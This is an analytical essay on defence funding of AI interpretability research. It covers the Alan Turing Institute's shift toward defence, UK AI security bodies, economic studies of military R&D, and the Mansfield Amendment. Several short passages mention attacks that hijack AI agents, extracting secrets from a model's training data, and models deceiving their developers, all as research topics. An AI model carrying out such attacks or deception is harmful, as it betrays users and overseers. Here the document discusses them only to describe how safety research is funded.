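Kyle couldn't simply give orders to the institute, which is a charity, but its finances made it hard for the trustees to refuse him. EPSRC had awarded it a core grant of £100 million over five years, starting at £18 million in 2024-25 and rising to £22 million in 2028-29. In the year before the letter, the institute had spent £9.2 million more than it received, and its free reserves of £11.1 million would have covered the loss of the core grant for about seven months.

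Kyle wrote that the institute should keep receiving the money it needed for its reforms, but that the government might review its longer-term funding in 2026. Employees took this as a threat to withdraw funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). They had reason to, since the offer came with a condition. On 15 August Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, agreed to do more on defence.

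### Older complaints about management

The institute was in trouble before Kyle wrote. A panel reviewing its first five years for EPSRC (2024) found clear value in its work but called its governance a "hindrance", as Times Higher Education reported. At the end of 2024, more than a fifth of the staff (93 employees) signed a letter declaring that they lacked confidence in the leadership. In April 2025 the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, announced that only 22 of 104 projects would go forward.

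Computer Weekly attributes the loss of 78 projects to Kyle's intervention. The institute's annual report attributes it to a change of strategy that followed an independent review in 2023 and conditions set by EPSRC. The dates support the institute's account, although managers would naturally prefer to present the cuts as their own plan. Girolami's announcement came three months before the letter. The 78 also include projects that had finished or moved to other organisations, so not all of them were cancelled. Innes wrote that the decisions were no reflection on the quality of the work.

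In August 2025 staff complained to the Charity Commission, alleging a "toxic internal culture". An opinion article from UnHerd (2025) dismissed them as aggrieved that their own projects had been cut, and blamed the institute for failing to prepare the government for major advances in technology. Losing a project gives someone a motive to complain, but it can't explain the whole dispute, because the 93 employees had signed their letter months before the cuts became public, and an outside panel with no jobs at stake had already criticised the institute's governance.

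UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body to which EPSRC belongs, received an anonymous whistleblowing complaint and passed it to the institute to investigate. It later received the institute's response to an independent review. Patrick Vallance, a minister, defended this in September by saying that the institute is an independent organisation responsible for its own complaints (Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025)). He was correct in law, but ministers respected the institute's independence much less when they wanted different research, as in Kyle's letter, than when its staff wanted help.

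Critics outside the institute thought the change would undermine Britain's hopes of becoming a leader in AI, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). Louis Mosley, who runs the British arm of Palantir, a company that sells software to the armed forces, told the BBC that the change was a good idea because the country was in "an AI arms race".

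The best argument against Kyle's request is that the core grant was the money the institute could most easily spend on questions that no agency had asked. GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence could already buy research from the institute through contracts, and they were evidently buying more of it. If defence priorities also determine how the grant is spent, the institute has very little left for anything else, which is roughly what Oreskes thinks happened to American marine biology. The government would reply that the institute had used its freedom to spread itself across more than 100 projects, which its own leaders had concluded was a mistake.

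### What the institute kept

The institute continued its health and environmental research after the first round of changes. In December 2025 it still had missions to build digital copies of patients' hearts, forecast the weather and cut carbon emissions, alongside a new one to defend critical infrastructure from cyberattack. Aardvark, a forecasting system that the institute's researchers support, runs on a desktop computer and matches the accuracy of the main American forecasting system while using about a tenth of the available data.

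Research on responsible AI fared worse, with no mission of its own in the annual report. The BBC describes it as a recent focus of the institute, which had just reported on romance scammers' use of AI. A "digital society and policy" group will respond to demand from government and others, so its researchers will have less freedom to choose their subjects.

Most of the people involved in the dispute soon left. Innes announced her departure in early September 2025, and Kyle lost the technology post in a reshuffle the same month. Gurr left in spring 2026 to chair the competition regulator, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*. But the policy continued. In April 2026 an independent panel that UKRI appointed judged the institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory", and recommended a single mission with national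 resilience, security and defence at its core (UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*). It also told the institute to reinstate external scientific advice, so the institute had evidently been choosing its new direction without much outside advice.

George Williamson, who became the institute's chief executive in May, previously ran the government unit that builds gadgets for Britain's spy agencies. He has made "national resilience" the institute's main focus, Stan (2026) reports in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*. After the US government temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June, Williamson warned against depending solely on "systems we can't inspect or control". He wants the institute to build smaller, nationally owned models. It tried something similar in 2025, when a team spent six weeks on a 3-billion-parameter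 model that could run on a laptop. The model performed comparably to the best large ones on one task, answering health queries, and the team published its code.

Owning a model would also let British researchers run causal tests on its internal parts. Even the institute's Fundamental Research directorate was hiring for the new agenda. In October 2026 it advertised a post in "sovereign language modelling" at up to £115,000 a year (The Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*).

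"Resilience" is a broader word than "defence". Williamson listed climate shocks among the dangers facing the country in a speech prepared for 17 November, according to Retail Times' *UK needs new AI capabilities* (2026), and the institute published five "resilience goals" alongside it. A weather forecaster could fit under "resilience" without changing subject. Navy staff once made up a military relevance for Briscoe's oceanography, and British scientists may now end up writing such justifications themselves in their applications.

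At the end of November, reviewers found "positive progress" on value for money (Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026)). The core grant for 2026-27 is £20 million. The latest accounts on the charity register end in March 2025, when the institute had 433 employees, four fewer than a year earlier, and annual spending of £58.1 million. They therefore don't show how many people left after the letter or how much money moved to defence.

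### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024, with initial funding of £8.22 million. It connects GCHQ, GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre and Dstl with universities and companies, and the Turing Institute is a founding member. The laboratory had a security purpose from the start, so setting it up did not require moving anyone away from civilian work.

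It covers security threats to and from AI, such as attacks that hijack an AI agent. This excludes much AI research, but academics who join may learn which attacks worry the agencies, something they would struggle to find out otherwise.

Publication could be more difficult. GCHQ both spies on foreign systems and helps protect British ones, so it has the same reasons as the NSA to keep some flaws secret. In the annual report, Gurr describes the laboratory in one sentence, without saying who selects the projects or who may hold back a paper. AI Forge had nationality restrictions, but it told universities in advance that it wanted open-source results.

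### The AI Security Institute

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. He could do this without financial pressure because the institute was part of his own department. Being in a civilian department kept the institute outside the defence ministry's control, but it had less protection from a minister than the Turing Institute had as a charity.

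The institute has nevertheless become an important funder of open research. In July 2025, the month of Kyle's letter to Gurr, it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund with contributions from other governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic. Researchers propose their own projects under a published list of problems, including interpretability, and can receive up to £1 million each. The list steers their research, as DARPA's challenges do, but applicants don't have to name a military user.

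The institute's budget is growing quickly. In October 2026 the government promised it an extra £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than the Turing Institute's five-year core grant. The institute is also working more closely with the security agencies. That month it issued the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) jointly with the National Cyber Security Centre and others.

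Suppose a university researcher wants to find out how language models store facts. The Alignment Project could fund this as interpretability research in its own right. The security laboratory would be more likely to support it if the researcher could connect it to an attack, such as one that extracts secrets from a model's memory. At the Turing Institute, the researcher would now have the best chance by promising a more resilient national model.

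The three would also handle an awkward result differently. A university grant-holder who found a way to make a model reveal any secret in its training data could ordinarily decide when to publish, perhaps after warning the developers. A researcher working with GCHQ's data or staff might need the agency's agreement first. The AI Security Institute's own employees are in between. They published their findings on the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model anyone can download. But they need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before its release, so they have to consider what the developer will tolerate as well as what the public ought to know.

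## What studies of defence research money have measured

A single case can't show what would have happened without the defence money. Economists have tried to estimate this by comparing companies that narrowly won a military award with companies that narrowly lost, and industries that get a lot of defence funding with industries that get little or none. None of these studies is about interpretability, but they bear on how agencies should word their requirements and on whether defence money increases the total amount of research or only redirects it.

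### Open and specified topics at the US Air Force

In 2018 the US Air Force began running two kinds of competition side by side in a federal programme that pays small businesses for research. In "Conventional" competitions, it named the technology it wanted, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In "Open" competitions, a company could propose anything it thought the Air Force might need.

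Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, studied 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. Evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the Air Force funded as many of the top ones as its budget allowed. The researchers compared companies just above and just below the cutoff, because the winners as a whole had better proposals to begin with. If the money runs out after the 40th proposal, the 40th and the 41st are probably about equally good, but only one company gets an award. A consistent difference between the two groups is therefore probably an effect of winning.

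| What happened to the company later | Effect of winning an Open award | Effect of winning a Conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside the programme | Up 11.4 percentage points | No significant effect |
| Venture capital investment | Up 12 points | No effect |
| Any patent | Up 8.9 points | Possibly a fall |
| Highly original patent | Up 7 points | No effect |
| Further awards from the same programme | No effect | Probably a rise |

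For every 100 companies that won an Open award, about 11 more went on to get an ordinary defence contract than would have without the award. The margin of error is wide, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Open awards were also smaller, at about $50,000 for three months' work, compared with $150,000 for nine months' work under a Conventional award. Companies that won Conventional awards mostly seem to have become better at winning more of them.

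The advantage of an Open award remained among 507 companies that had tried a Conventional competition before entering an Open one. In that group, an Open award raised the chance of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points. Differences between applicants might otherwise have explained the result, since Open applicants were about four times as likely as Conventional applicants to have venture capital already.

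The researchers also measured how narrow each Conventional topic was by how similar its proposals were to one another. Companies that won awards on broader topics later produced more and better patents, while awards on the narrowest topics seemed to discourage patenting. The evidence that broader topics also led to more defence contracts was weaker. Open winners spent their three months looking for someone in the Air Force who might buy the product, so some of their later contracts could have come from that search rather than from the breadth of the topic.

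The study has other limitations. It counted a later contract as adoption of the technology even if the contract was for something else. Rathje worked for the Air Force, which had an interest in the reform's success, although the finding that older competitions achieved so little reflects poorly on the Air Force. The study covers small companies doing applied, unclassified work. A university team that explains why a model fails may never file a patent or need an investor, so patents and investment may be poor measures of its work.

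The result applies best to IARPA's Solutions Marketplace, which also invites companies to pitch tools that no agency has asked for. It is harder to apply to AI Forge. Howell and colleagues think openness works because companies know of technologies the military doesn't. Interpretability researchers likewise know more than an agency about which methods are promising, but the agency knows more about which failures would be disastrous, and an entirely open call would waste that knowledge. The study still supports keeping the challenges broad. It isn't evidence against numerical targets like those in LocUS, because it measured how broad the topics were, not how precisely the Air Force tested results.

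### Does defence money displace private research?

If a country has a limited number of good engineers, a defence contract may just move them from commercial work to defence work, leaving total research unchanged. But a contract might also pay for a laboratory or for scientific training that a company can use again in its own projects.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tested this with data on 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009, and on more than 12,000 French companies. They looked at changes in public funding that followed from national defence budgets, because a simple comparison of industries that received more and less public money could be skewed by governments deliberately helping struggling industries. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, American military research spending rose for reasons unrelated to any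 particular industry's prospects, and aerospace gained far more than textiles.

They found that a 10 per cent increase in public funding led to about 5 per cent more research paid for by companies the following year. At the average level of spending in the data, an extra public dollar brought in about six private dollars.

The six-dollar figure is large because private spending was large to begin with. In an industry where companies spend $116 million of their own money on research and the government adds $10 million, another $1 million from the government would be a 10 per cent increase. Companies would respond by spending 5.2 per cent more, or $6 million. In American aerospace, where the government paid for nearly half the research in 2002, the same percentages imply only about 64 cents of private money for each public dollar. The estimate for individual French companies was €0.85 per euro.

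This is good evidence that defence research doesn't usually crowd out private research, but the percentages don't transfer to AI. If AI companies spent $100 billion on research and the government spent $15 million on interpretability, then by the same formula another $1.5 million of public money would bring in more than $5 billion of private research spending, which is absurd. The study also counts only research inside companies, while AI Forge pays universities. And it measures how much research companies do, not what they study, so it can't show whether an AI company would respond to a public programme by hiring more interpretability researchers or by leaving the problem to the universities.

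The effect of funding could also depend on the supply of specialists. Moretti and colleagues found signs that public money increased the number of research workers more than their pay, though their most careful estimates were too imprecise to confirm this. Interpretability is a small field that takes years to learn, so a sudden increase in funding might mostly raise salaries until universities have trained more people.

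When one country's government paid for more research, companies in the same industry abroad usually increased their own research too. Privately funded research had no such effect, and sometimes discouraged foreign competitors. The economists suggest that publicly funded research may be more basic, or that governments may require researchers to publish it. AI Forge's preference for open-source results would fit this pattern, and companies in rival countries could also benefit.

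Moretti and colleagues found that defence research had a modest effect on productivity. A permanent increase in defence research worth 1 per cent of an industry's output raised annual productivity growth from about 0.98 to 1.06 per cent. They didn't compare defence funding with civilian funding, and they don't claim that defence is the best way to pay for research.

### The lasting effects of wartime research

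America's largest burst of defence research came during the Second World War. Between 1940 and 1945 the Office of Scientific Research and Development, under the engineer Vannevar Bush, signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in today's money. At the peak, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, followed the effects to 1970. They grouped patents by county and technology, and compared places where the office had paid for a lot of invention with those where it had paid for none. The two groups had followed similar trends before the war. By 1970, the places with the most wartime research were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, electronics patents in 1960 were ten times their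 pre-war level.

Neither later government money nor the wartime contractors' own patents explain this. New companies set up near the laboratories, others moved in, and inventors learned from one another. The wartime research also shifted American invention as a whole towards electronics and communications. In the fields the office had funded most heavily, patenting rose over 50 per cent more in the United States than in Britain and France after the war.

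Senator Harley Kilgore complained during the war that too much of the money went to big companies and a few universities, which would concentrate the benefits. Gross and Sampat think the results support his view. AI Forge's limit of one abstract per university is a small protection against the same problem.

The wartime programmes resembled AI Forge in bringing researchers, manufacturers and military users together, which Gross and Sampat believe was important, but they were much larger. At the first-cycle limit of $1.5 million per project, $9 billion would pay for 6,000 AI Forge projects. Gross and Sampat also doubt how far their findings apply to today's much bigger and more international research system. The change in research direction is the finding most relevant to interpretability, because a young field has fewer settled habits than physics had in 1940, and a smaller sum might be enough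 to redirect it.

### Forman and Kevles on American physics

Historians were arguing about military money's effect on the direction of research long before economists counted patents. In *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), Paul Forman argued that military money redirected American physics between 1940 and 1960 towards devices and techniques the armed forces could use. His main example was the field that produced the maser, the forerunner of the laser. Physicists thought they were spending the military's money on their own interests, but Forman thought this freedom was largely an illusion.

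Daniel Kevles replied in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990) that Forman's argument assumes physics had a true course from which it could be diverted. Kevles thought it had none, because physics is whatever physicists do. He also argued that physicists helped build the American defence system, as advisers as well as researchers, rather than merely serving it.

Kevles is right that nobody can identify the physics that would have existed without the Cold War. But a weaker version of Forman's claim can still hold, because a funder can change what gets studied even if no subject is the natural one to study. Oreskes makes this kind of argument about marine biology. Gross and Sampat's figures support the weaker claim for invention, although patents are a poor measure of what physicists wanted to understand.

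Interpretability research has never been purely academic either, because AI companies have done much of it. It is more useful to compare the questions that different funders support. AI Forge's second list, for example, dropped the general study of how a model reaches its decisions. The field loses little if other funders support that work. But if university researchers abandon it because funding is available for predicting failures instead, DARPA's money will have redirected their research.

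### The Mansfield Amendment

In November 1969, the U.S. Congress tried to make universities less dependent on the military by barring the defence department from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The provision, section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*, became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader.

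Mansfield wanted the department to have a much smaller role in choosing university research, rather than to choose more useful projects. Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research* reported in February 1970 that the department planned to spend $311 million on academic research, more than the $277 million planned for the National Science Foundation. Mansfield suggested cutting the military's share to a quarter of the foundation's by the middle of 1971. Civilian agencies could take over the rest if Congress gave them the money, and he thought the loss would be no "national calamity" if it didn't.

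John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, disputed the figures and defended the arrangement. He argued that the department needed its own contact with scientists because it had to spot useful results early and change its plans. If the National Science Foundation paid for the work, he said, it would be an ineffective middleman that didn't understand the military's problems. DARPA could give a similar reason today for leading AI Forge rather than leaving it to the foundation.

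Foster's deputy, Donald MacArthur, told Physics Today that the new test was hard to apply because he could rarely connect a project to a military function in one step, but could do it in three. If three steps are allowed, almost any research is relevant. For example, understanding how a language model stores facts might help engineers remove a wrong one, which might improve an intelligence summary, which might inform a commander. People would disagree about whether that research has a "direct" relationship to informing a commander.

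The Defense Department gave its reviewers no common criteria, and their decisions varied widely. *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, a report by the congressional auditor then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), records that Army headquarters reversed 14 of the 28 rejections made by its field offices. The Navy first rejected 5 of its 200 general physics projects, and then 47. It also dropped a 14-year study of tooth decay on the grounds that most sailors don't stay in the Navy for long. The Air Force dropped research on collisions between birds and aircraft.

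The armed services rejected 434 of about 6,600 projects. Those that were due money that year accounted for $8.8 million, or about 2 per cent of the research budget. This understates the loss, because many of the projects would have continued for years. Even so, a separate budget cut of 13 to 15 per cent did more immediate damage. Nuclear physics suffered more than most fields. The Air Force ended support for 26 nuclear physics projects that had cost $12 million. The National Science Foundation asked for a larger budget to rescue some of the best work.

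In October 1970 the U.S. Congress loosened the test, requiring only that the secretary of defence see a "potential relationship" between the research and a military function.

Many histories of AI blame the amendment for a shortage of money in the 1970s, sometimes called the first "AI winter". AI was vulnerable to the amendment because most of its federal money came from ARPA and other parts of the defence department, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). But ARPA rejected none of its own projects. GAO thought ARPA had interpreted the law too generously, and questioned a $9.6 million project to develop computer tools for the behavioural sciences. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, argues that the AI community grew steadily during the decade.

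The amendment could still have affected AI research without ending any project. Managers who have to write a military justification for every renewal will tend to prefer work that is easy to justify, so a field's range of subjects can narrow even as the field grows. Narrowing is the more likely danger for interpretability. A relevance rule would probably not stop DARPA from funding it, but would favour researchers who promise to explain why a drone misidentified a lorry over those studying how neural networks represent information in general.

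### Who will take defence money, and who may

A defence programme can attract only researchers who are willing to work for the military. In 2020 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a survey of American AI professionals, most of whom felt positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the defence department. They were more willing if the project had a humanitarian use. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They had little trust in national militaries and overwhelmingly opposed working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected less to other military work, especially logistics.

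Both surveys are old, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon may have hardened opinions on either side since then. But they suggest that a project's purpose matters more to researchers than the source of its money. Interpretability research is hard to classify by purpose, because a better understanding of how a drone selects targets could both prevent a mistaken attack and persuade reviewers to approve the drone.

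Researchers who are willing to take defence money may still not be eligible for it. AI Forge bars people on temporary visas from leading projects, and the Pentagon also checks whether the academics it funds have ties to rival states. A May 2025 report by the Pentagon's inspector general found that two people were responsible for overseeing the vetting of 27,000 research awards. Sternstein (2026) reports in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* that the department now plans to have AI do the screening.

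The rules don't disqualify a researcher just for writing a paper with a scientist in China, so the department has to weigh each researcher's outside funding and affiliations. David Cattler, who until September 2025 ran the agency that vets people for security clearances, told Sternstein that automated tools are very useful for finding patterns, but that human analysts must assess context and intent. Some academics fear a repeat of the China Initiative, under which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges.

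Their fear is reasonable even if the software is good. Hidden ties are probably rare, so most of the researchers it flags could be honest, just as most of the models flagged in the hypothetical trojan test were clean. An analyst can clear the honest ones only by finding out why the software flagged them, so the Pentagon will need explanations it can trust for the software's decisions about who may do interpretability research.

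This vetting probably matters more for AI than for most subjects, because many of the field's graduate students and researchers come from abroad, and some of them may decide not to apply.

### Civilian money for interpretability

Researchers who can't or won't take defence money can seek funding elsewhere. In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced $10 million for 27 projects on the science of AI safety, an average of about $370,000 each. That month Open Philanthropy, another philanthropic funder, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. Britain's Alignment Project started with £15 million. All three funds cover interpretability along with other research.

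DARPA hasn't published a total for AI Forge. Ten awards a year at the first-cycle limit would total $15 million, about the size of these civilian funds. Each project would be several times larger than Schmidt Sciences' average, so AI Forge might have more influence over which expensive experiments are run than over the field as a whole.

Physicists in 1969 were in a weaker position than interpretability researchers are now. The defence department spent an estimated $236 million on basic and applied physics. MacArthur said it spent about $39 million on basic physics alone, compared with about $32 million from the National Science Foundation, but a physicist who needed electronics or new materials had few alternatives to the military. An interpretability researcher whom DARPA turns down can apply to a philanthropist, the British government or an AI company.

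These funders have preferences too. Philanthropists who worry about catastrophe may pay to find out whether a model is deceiving its developers but have little interest in whether a supply officer can understand its mistakes. They also can't supply the agencies' records of what went wrong, which a researcher would need to study failures in military use.
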